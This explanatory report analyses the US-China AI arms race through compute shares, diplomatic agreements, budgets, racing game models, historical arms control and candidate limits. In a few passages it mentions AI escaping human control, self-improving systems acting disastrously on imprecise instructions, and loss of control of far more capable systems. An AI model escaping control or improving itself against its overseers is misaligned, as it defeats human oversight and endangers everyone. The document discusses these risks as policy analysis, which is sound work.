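# Preventing an AI arms race between China and the United States: diplomacy, verification and Europe's influence

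## What the two powers are competing over, and what they have agreed

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both are adding it to their armed forces. An AI arms race is a competition in which each state speeds up its AI development, above all for military use, because it fears the other's gains. The term covers three rivalries that involve different people and move at different speeds. Armed forces want AI in weapons and command posts, companies want to build the most capable general-purpose models, and both governments want the chips and data centres that all of this requires. The two governments agreed in 2023 to start talking about AI. They have since agreed on some principles and a way to warn each other when something goes wrong, but they have not agreed to limit what either country may build.

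### How a model is made and run

An AI model of the current kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or a satellite image, into an output. Training software starts with random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of some text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of chips or more, often for months. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes very little computing by comparison for a single question, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs whole data centres.

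The weights are stored as a computer file, which makes them hard to control. Anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid for the training. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data, for a small fraction of the cost of the original run. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, while others guard them against theft.

Compute is the computing power that training and running consume. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, performs about 10^15 of these a second at the precision usual in training. It has become the unit for comparing countries: one "H100-equivalent" is any amount of hardware that does the same work. Suppose a developer keeps 100,000 H100s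 busy at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Where the frontier begins is a matter of judgement, and governments have started to make that judgement themselves. Heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that, under a White House order of June 2026, the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, will test new models against a secret benchmark and decide which of them qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected American and Chinese negotiators to try to agree on a definition too.

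AI is among the clearest examples of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help programmers fix them or hackers exploit them. Anthropic, an American AI company, withheld its Mythos model from public release for that reason, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

### Why Washington says "superintelligence"

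Among researchers, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US government has used the word, or the abbreviation SI, for AI of every kind. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and a week later he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The official reason is that the old name understates what current systems can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* instead attributes the change to growing public discontent with AI over electricity prices and jobs, and reports that 71 per cent of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails.

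The order changed the name but not the scope. It defines SI as whatever the existing federal statute counts as artificial intelligence. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. This easily includes software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. So when American officials say that SI must not act alone in war, they mean today's AI as well as some future machine. When they speak of an "SI race", they mean the ordinary commercial and military competition.

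### The three competitions

Military AI is the part of the rivalry closest to a traditional arms race. Targeting software sorts through images and intercepted signals and proposes targets. Command-support software summarises the state of a battle and recommends moves. Cyber operators use models to look for ways into an opponent's networks or to defend their own. Drones range from remotely piloted aircraft, whose operators choose each target, to autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Anews, a Turkish news channel, explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

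Much of AI's military appeal is speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon is reorganising for the same contest. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reported in the Epoch Times.

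The competition over frontier models is mainly between companies. *AI power play* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) counts 40 foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many products) from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe, apparently for a single year, probably 2024. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on a database of notable models, attributes nearly all the compute used for frontier training to the United States and China. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research institute Epoch AI. Washington nevertheless treats the American companies' lead as a national asset. "But whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after meeting Xi Jinping, China's leader, in November.

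Chips and data centres are the physical layer of the competition, and the most lopsided. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States also competes by restricting which chips Chinese buyers may have.

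Compute makes frontier models possible, and an army can adapt an existing model with modest changes instead of training its own. A company trains the model on general text and code, and the army then fine-tunes it on military documents or connects it to its own maps, sensors and software. This has already happened on both sides. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions tied to the People's Liberation Army had built a military question-answering tool, ChatBIT, on a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security.

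The link is limited, because a drone that recognises a tank can run on a small, cheap chip, so a country well behind in frontier models may still field dangerous autonomous weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington on AI talks with Beijing, goes further. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that requiring a human in major military operations has nothing to do with competition. On paper he is right, because such a rule doesn't limit anyone's access to chips. But Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will follow whatever the machine recommends unless someone has defined in advance which decisions humans must make. If so, the race for speed can leave the rule with little practical effect while both sides claim to keep it.

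### Who holds the world's compute

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, China about a tenth and the European Union about a twentieth. Estimates of the American and European shares are fairly consistent. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tomorrow's market today* (2026) cites an estimate by Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, of around 78 per cent for the United States and about 5 per cent for the EU in 2026. The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026) gives 75 per cent for the United States and 5 per cent for Europe as a whole.

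China's share is harder to estimate, because analysts count different things. Using customs records and Chinese production data, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that about 10 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in China, against 72 per cent in the United States. Six months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling alone could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its ownership figures imply a world total of around 20 million, so the median would raise China's share from 5 to about 8 per cent.

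The estimate also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership database but puts China's share at 11 per cent, because it measures electrical power instead of calculations. The difference probably arises because Chinese-owned chips use more electricity for the same work. An older Epoch AI figure of 15 per cent, for May 2025, covers only large clusters of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)*, a survey of such clusters from the same spring, captured between 10 and 20 per cent of the world total, so country shares from such samples deserve caution.

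The gap is recent. In January 2020 the two countries had about the same AI-related computing capacity, according to the data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). Stanford HAI estimates that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and most of the growth has gone to a handful of American firms. Five of them own over 70 per cent of the total, and Google alone owns about a quarter. Europe's position may improve somewhat. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* counts about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation there at the start of 2026, against 1.4 million in the United States, a ratio of one to eleven. If developers complete everything they have confirmed or are likely to build, the ratio in 2030 will be at most about one to six.

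### What arms control is

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, defines arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. The definition is deliberately broad and does not require disarmament, trust or even a treaty.

Some agreements limit possession, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which obliged Washington and Moscow to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The counterpart for AI would be a ceiling on the compute in a training run, or a ban on holding a certain kind of autonomous weapon. Other agreements limit only use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited poison gas in war, but states could still make and store it. A promise that only a human will decide to fire a nuclear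 weapon would also limit use. Inspectors can count missiles, but they have much less to inspect under a rule about use, since in peacetime a state that intends to keep the rule may look the same as one that does not.

Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and exchanges of information, lower the risk of misreading the other side without imposing any limits. The model is the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the United States and China for a dialogue on AI like the one between the Cold War rivals, according to The Independent News' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at UN General Assembly*.

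### Steps from 2023 to November 2026

Every agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI is a statement about its use, a confidence-building measure or a decision to keep talking. The UN entries concern autonomous weapons or the general governance of AI.

- 15 November 2023: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in California, agree to open government talks on AI.
- 22 December 2023: The UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons.
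- 21 March 2024: The General Assembly adopts a US-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- 1 July 2024: The General Assembly adopts a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
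- 2 December 2024: The General Assembly mandates consultations on autonomous weapons in New York for 2025.
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24 reports.
- 21 September 2026: Bessent says the US has proposed a notification mechanism, in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).
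- 23 September 2026: The UN Security Council meets on AI at France's initiative.
- 25 September 2026: After Xi's visit to Washington, the US announces an incident channel, a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents.
- October 2026: In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states back negotiations on autonomous weapons, as Anews reports.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.
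- November 2026: Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) give their experts two more years to work on autonomous weapons.

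## What drives the race, and whether both sides gain by slowing it

Whether Washington and Beijing would both gain by slowing down depends partly on why they are speeding up. If each builds military AI mainly because it fears the other's, an agreement could remove some of the reason for building it. But if they would build it anyway, for other wars or for economic growth, a limit would make both give up something they want without reassuring either. The term "arms race" implies that fear is the motive, and it also implies a scale of effort that some specialists dispute.

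### Does the label fit?

Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, opened *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) by stating flatly that there was no AI arms race. He used a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which requires two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign policies. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of military competition rather than domestic politics. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25.

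Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capability and entanglement, but said they did not meet the one on spending. Analysts had found $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the total. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 per cent. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the side that learns to use the technology best will win.

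Six months later the Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. That was 42 per cent more than the previous year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Pentagon sought to raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that tests drones with special forces, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The administration also wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports.

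Much of the drone money is not for AI. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down $53.6 billion of it: $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defence against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.3 billion for staff and institutional systems, and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the item closest to AI. The total includes drones that soldiers steer by radio as well as drones that find their own targets.

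Congress may also never approve most of the money. The administration put it in a separate $350 billion package that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but in November Trump was still urging senators to pass it, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. The regular spending bills provide much less for the working group. A House committee approved $1 billion for it, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate's version has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

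Whether the United States meets its half of Wallace's test therefore depends on whether the package passes. With the package, defence spending would grow several times faster than his threshold. Without it, the regular request of $1.15 trillion (DefenseScoop, 2026) is about 9 per cent above the previous year's total before inflation, just short of the threshold. Spending on autonomy grows abnormally fast in either case, since even the House figure would more than quadruple the group's budget. But it starts from almost nothing, and the Senate's $6.2 billion is still about 0.6 per cent of its defence bill.

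For China, the evidence comes from the military's requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, tools to detect American vessels on and under the sea, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Chinese doctrine calls this stage of modernisation "intelligentization", and its core idea is to use AI to find and strike the weak points in an opponent's military systems. The PLA also hopes that decision-support software will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers. Much of the technology is civilian. According to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, the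 PLA is adopting commercial language models and has asked for off-the-shelf drones and robot dogs.

These documents establish what the PLA asked for, but one can only infer whether it received working systems and whether any unit uses them. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and Probasco and colleagues found none for a major weapon system. Their sample excludes everything classified, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the documents have since disappeared from the web and the researchers withheld the references. The sample also gives no growth rate for Chinese spending, which is needed to apply Wallace's test to both countries.

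Motive is even harder to establish. Many of the Chinese requests target American strengths at sea and in space, so the PLA is evidently building to counter the United States in particular. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China as a threat, but also Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it criticizes the armed forces for being slow to learn from modern battlefields. Drones have changed the war in Ukraine so much that the Pentagon would probably be buying them in large numbers even if China were friendly.

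Some critics would drop the phrase "arms race". CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects that AI is not a weapon and that people usually declare an arms race to demand more spending or attack whoever is in office. Lawfare, a national-security publication, adds that the word "race" implies a finish line, which makes every rule look like a delay. These are good objections to the phrase, but they are weaker against the narrower claim that each government speeds up partly because of the other. The Chinese requests and the American budget papers both support that claim.

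### The security dilemma

Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma. In Robert Jervis's standard definition, from 1978, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. The PLA's interest in finding submarines is an example. A Chinese planner can see it as protection against a navy that operates close to China's coast, while an American planner sees a threat to submarines the United States relies on. Probasco and colleagues advise Washington to invest in deception and in ways of blinding Chinese sensors. If it does, the Chinese planner has a reason to order better sensors, even if neither side wants a war.

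Arming can still make sense. Charles Glaser, another theorist of the security dilemma, pointed out that making a rival less secure may deter it from attacking. But if the rival responds, both sides can end up poorer and no safer, or even less safe. The case for restraint is therefore strongest if the rival is mostly afraid and weakest if it would exploit any opening. Each government has to guess which kind of rival it faces, because a build-up looks much the same in either case.

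One way AI makes the dilemma worse is by speeding up decisions. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, asked what the United States would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. An army that keeps humans in charge may then feel forced to remove them. Stock markets went through something similar with automated trading, which contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt a war.

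Haste can also cut testing short. Schedule pressure led the programme developing the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Machine-learning systems are harder to test than aircraft because they can fail in unfamiliar ways when conditions differ from their training. They are also harder to compare. As Scharre told Rodriguez, a general can count the other side's aircraft but may be unable to learn whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting.

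### When a shared danger is enough

A small game shows how fear of an accident might stop two rivals, and how much trust that would take. The numbers are invented. If both sides restrain themselves, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. But whenever anyone races, an accident happens with probability p and costs each side 10. On average, then, a side receives:

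| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | −10p |
| It races | 4 − 10p | 1 − 10p |

Both sides do better by restraining together than by racing together, whatever the value of p. Even with no risk of accident, each side gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. But each may be tempted to cheat, because if p is below 0.1, racing gives a side a better result than restraint no matter what the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes essentially this picture to people who want to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

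Once p exceeds 0.1, cheating on a restrained partner no longer pays, because 4 − 10p is now less than 3. Mutual restraint can hold without anyone to enforce it. Mutual racing can persist too, since a side that expects the other to race still gets 1 more by joining in. Everything then depends on expectations. Let q be a side's confidence that the other will restrain itself. Restraint is the better choice if

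3q − 10p(1 − q) > (4 − 10p)q + (1 − 10p)(1 − q),

which simplifies to q > 1/(10p). At p = 0.12 a side should restrain itself only if it is more than 83 per cent sure of the other. At p = 0.2 it needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. A government can therefore believe that racing is dangerous, prefer a joint slowdown, and still race because it doubts that its rival will slow down.

The danger of an accident does not deter a side whose rival will race regardless, because that side faces the same risk whether or not it races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a full model on this effect and concludes that both sides race however large the catastrophe would be. The result depends heavily on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each racer instead adds its own risk, the probability of an accident is p with one racer and 2p with two.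 Against a racing rival, restraint then yields −10p and racing yields 1 − 20p. Restraint is better when p exceeds 0.1, whatever the other side does, so the confidence threshold disappears.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on the kind of accident. If an AI escaped human control and could harm everyone, a second one might add little to the danger. But each additional military that skips testing probably does add to the danger of accidents such as a drone firing on a ship in peacetime. A government may therefore have good reason to test its own weapons properly, even without assurance that the other side will do the same.

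### What larger models add

Governments in an AI race choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

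If no team knows any capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Adding a third team raises it to 67 per cent, while halving the enmity between the two teams reduces it to zero. If all capabilities are public instead, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a team with a narrow lead wins with little safety. Averaged over the possible leads, the chance of disaster for two teams is then 67 per cent at full enmity and 42 per cent at half.

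Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information is dangerous, because teams that know the contest is close take more risks. Later work points partly the other way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. Much as in the small game above, the firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, but a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because the teams in the 2013 model can't make agreements, so they can only use information to compete harder. Two governments trying to keep an agreement need some information to know whether it is working.

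In 2023, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager added the price of compute to a model of this kind of race. They found that more expensive compute makes evenly matched rivals safer if spending improves performance faster than it improves safety, and less safe otherwise. Subsidising the more productive competitor is also often better for overall safety than giving the same money to the less productive one, which lends some support to people who want a careful leader to stay ahead.

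An experiment with human players complicates the case for a strong leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants were not governments and their choices could not cause real accidents, so the result may not apply to states. Still, a larger lead leaves the other side further behind, and models that favour a strong leader may underestimate what that side will do to catch up.

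### Racing, pacing and halting

The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead and sees little reason to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, VOA reported, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and called the technology "almost completely good", though he said some bad elements need watching. The best argument for this position is historical. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing, Scharre notes, but by 1900 it had 6 per cent and Europe had 62 per cent, largely because Europe had industrialised first. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the earth's land.

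If AI matters as much as steam and electricity did, the payoff in the small game for racing when the other side does not should be far higher than 4. If it were 8, say, mutual restraint would hold only if the chance of an accident exceeded 50 per cent. A government that also doubts China's promises has little reason to hold back. But this argument assumes that a lead would last long enough to be decisive and that China would move at the same pace whatever the Americans did. *Against racing to AGI* disputes both how much the winner would gain and whether China's pace is fixed. It argues that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race too, and then bears the added risk for a smaller advantage.

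In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a middle course, calling on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the most advanced work so that safety can keep up. He combined this with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to an opinion piece in The Brussels Times. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call, as did Elon Musk and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it.

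The strongest argument for Amodei's plan is the finding that a narrow lead makes disaster more likely. In the 2013 model with public capabilities and full enmity, a winner who is 0.2 ahead has a 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and one who is 0.5 ahead has a 50 per cent chance. A leader with a larger lead can use the extra time for testing. But under the plan China would have to accept both a slower pace and second place, and the slowdown can't cover both countries unless China agrees.

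Beijing took the proposal as an attempt at containment. The Foreign Ministry dismissed it as fearmongering, and Global Times, a state newspaper, called it a Cold War playbook. According to The Brussels Times, China might refuse a ceiling even if it took the risks seriously, because it would lose by freezing a position it expects to improve. Chinese models are catching up, and the country is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, the American share of traffic fell from around 70 to around 30 per cent in a year. Traffic doesn't measure revenue, however, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

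Suppose that, in the small game, mutual restraint is worth only 2 to China because it locks in second place, and the other numbers stay the same. Restraint would then be China's best response to American restraint only if p exceeded 0.2. Even at p = 0.3, China would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that the United States would show restraint, while the United States, still getting 3 from mutual restraint, would need to be only 33 per cent sure that China would. An agreement that looks balanced to the United States may therefore need a concession elsewhere, perhaps on chips or trade, before it looks balanced to China.

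Others want to stop before anyone builds superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced development and ban artificial superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, whoever finishes first gains nothing, because they lose control along with everyone else. Racing alone would then be worth less than restraint, even without counting the accident.

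A halt would achieve this only if it bound every developer able to build such a system, not just those in one country. Governments would also need to agree where to stop before anyone knew exactly which step was the dangerous one. Racing makes that step harder to identify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

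### Disputes about facts and about values

Some of these disagreements are about facts that nobody can settle yet: how likely a serious accident is, whether China is really closing the gap, whether a second racer adds to the danger, and whether either side would notice the other cheating. The probability of a serious accident matters more than any other number in the game. People who want to race and people who want to halt often differ mainly in their estimates of these things, and a large, well-documented accident would probably shift both groups' views.

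How bad it would be to lose is partly a question of values. Two Americans might agree on every probability above and still recommend opposite policies, because one regards Chinese dominance in AI as nearly as bad as a catastrophe and the other regards it as a painful commercial defeat. Enmity in the 2013 model represents how bad losing would be. It depends on what the winner would do, which is a factual question, but also on how much risk to everybody, including people in countries with no part in the decision, is morally acceptable to keep a rival from winning.

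The two governments also mean different things by risk. Kevin Allison argues in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. He expected the September summit to produce at best a hotline, a working group or a framework for talks. His colleague Emily Otto sees common ground in the problem of control. She argues that either country would be frantic to stop an AI that began to improve itself and carried out imprecise instructions in a disastrous way. She would start in the United States, by forbidding any laboratory there to automate its research and development completely.

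## Choosing what to limit

Otto's rule would restrict how laboratories work, but negotiators could limit other things. A limit on decisions could allow only people to order the launch of nuclear weapons, and a limit on weapons could cover autonomous systems that target people. A limit on conduct would forbid actions such as letting AI run attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure. A limit on capability would stop developers from building models that score above a threshold on some test. A limit on inputs would cap the compute in a training run. The choice largely determines who has to sign, what inspectors would look for and how much each army gives up.

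### Why some limits held

States usually compete in military technology without agreeing on limits. To explain the exceptions, Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) reviews attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties on cluster munitions. They found that states want a limit when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. The limit is more likely to last if everyone knows what it prohibits, if few countries have to agree, and if each can tell whether the others are complying.

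A weapon's military value matters most in deciding whether states will give it up. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, yet most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals, because nothing else gives them the same advantage. Which weapons people find horrifying depends as much on custom as on logic. Police forces and hunters, for example, use expanding bullets, which most armies have avoided since a ban in 1899.

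A clear limit can help even enemies who are not talking to each other. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but they hardly used gas in battle. Schelling argued that this was because both sides can recognise a rule of "no gas", while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. "No AI" would be a poor rule by this standard. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrial technology, since armies also use AI to schedule repairs and process images.

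The United States and the Soviet Union made complicated rules work during the Cold War. It helped that only two governments had to agree, and that the rules covered what each built or deployed in peacetime, when the temptation to cheat was weaker than in war.

Countries can sometimes check compliance with an arms treaty without inspectors. The naval treaty of 1922 had no verification provision, perhaps because its signatories assumed they could see one another's warships under construction. The 1987 missile treaty did need inspectors, because it banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

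### Blinding lasers and submarines

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross. In the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away.

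These products made the threat believable. At the last preparatory meeting, only the United States opposed a new protocol outright. It changed its position on 1 September 1995, after a report by Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress. Six weeks later the CCW's members adopted the ban.

States agreed to ban blinding lasers partly because the ban was narrow. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep their range-finders and targeting lasers, even though these sometimes blind people by accident, and could still dazzle an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth reported that, as of 2022, no military had fielded a banned laser.

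The rules for submarines required much more. Under the law of naval war before 1914, a warship had to warn a merchant vessel before sinking it and get the crew to safety. A submarine had no room for the crew, and it had to surface to give a warning, which exposed it to gunfire and ramming. German captains mostly followed the rules at first. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told their crews they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and in January 1917 Germany announced it would sink ships without warning. Governments restated the old rules in 1930 and 1936, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

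The submarine rules failed largely because a captain who obeyed them gave up the submarine's main advantage. A rule requiring a person to approve every target could fail for the same reason, since it slows the weapon and makes it depend on a radio link the enemy can jam.

Accidents can also end restraint. Britain and Germany tried to avoid deliberate attacks on each other's civilians until 24 August 1940, when German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed. If an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target, the other side would find it just as hard to tell a mistake from a decision to escalate.

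### Five candidates compared

The scores below are judgements about how these factors apply to the United States and China in late 2026. Scharre and Lamberth did not grade these five options. A high score counts in a limit's favour in every column except military cost, where it counts against the limit.

| Object of the limit | Shared interest | Military cost of restraint | Clarity of the line | Observability |
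|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision: nuclear launch | High. Neither government wants software to start a nuclear war. | Low. Leaders keep a choice they already want to make themselves. | High. A launch order is a single, identifiable act. | Low. Both sides keep their launch procedures secret. |
| Weapon: autonomous systems that target people | Medium. Both fear accidental clashes, but both want weapons that react faster. | High. Armies would lose weapons that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. | Medium. A weapon aimed at vehicles also kills the people inside. | Low. An autonomous drone can look just like a remotely piloted one. |
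| Conduct: AI-run attacks on critical infrastructure | Medium. Both depend on vulnerable networks, but each may want to disable the other's in a war. | Medium. Human hackers could still attack, though more slowly. | Low. People and AI may share the work, and spying can resemble preparation for an attack. | Medium. Victims notice damage but may not learn who or what caused it. |
| Capability: models above a tested threshold | Medium. Both could suffer if a model escaped control, but each wants the best one. | High. One model can serve intelligence, planning and cyber operations, so a ceiling affects them all. | Low. The result depends on the test and on how hard the testers push the model. | Low. A developer can keep a model and its scores secret. |
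| Input: training compute | Low. Washington wants to keep its lead, and Beijing doesn't want to freeze its deficit. | High. A cap low enough to matter would deny armies stronger models. | High. A total in FLOP is a number, although better algorithms make each FLOP go further. | Medium. Large data centres are hard to hide, but their calculations are not visible. |

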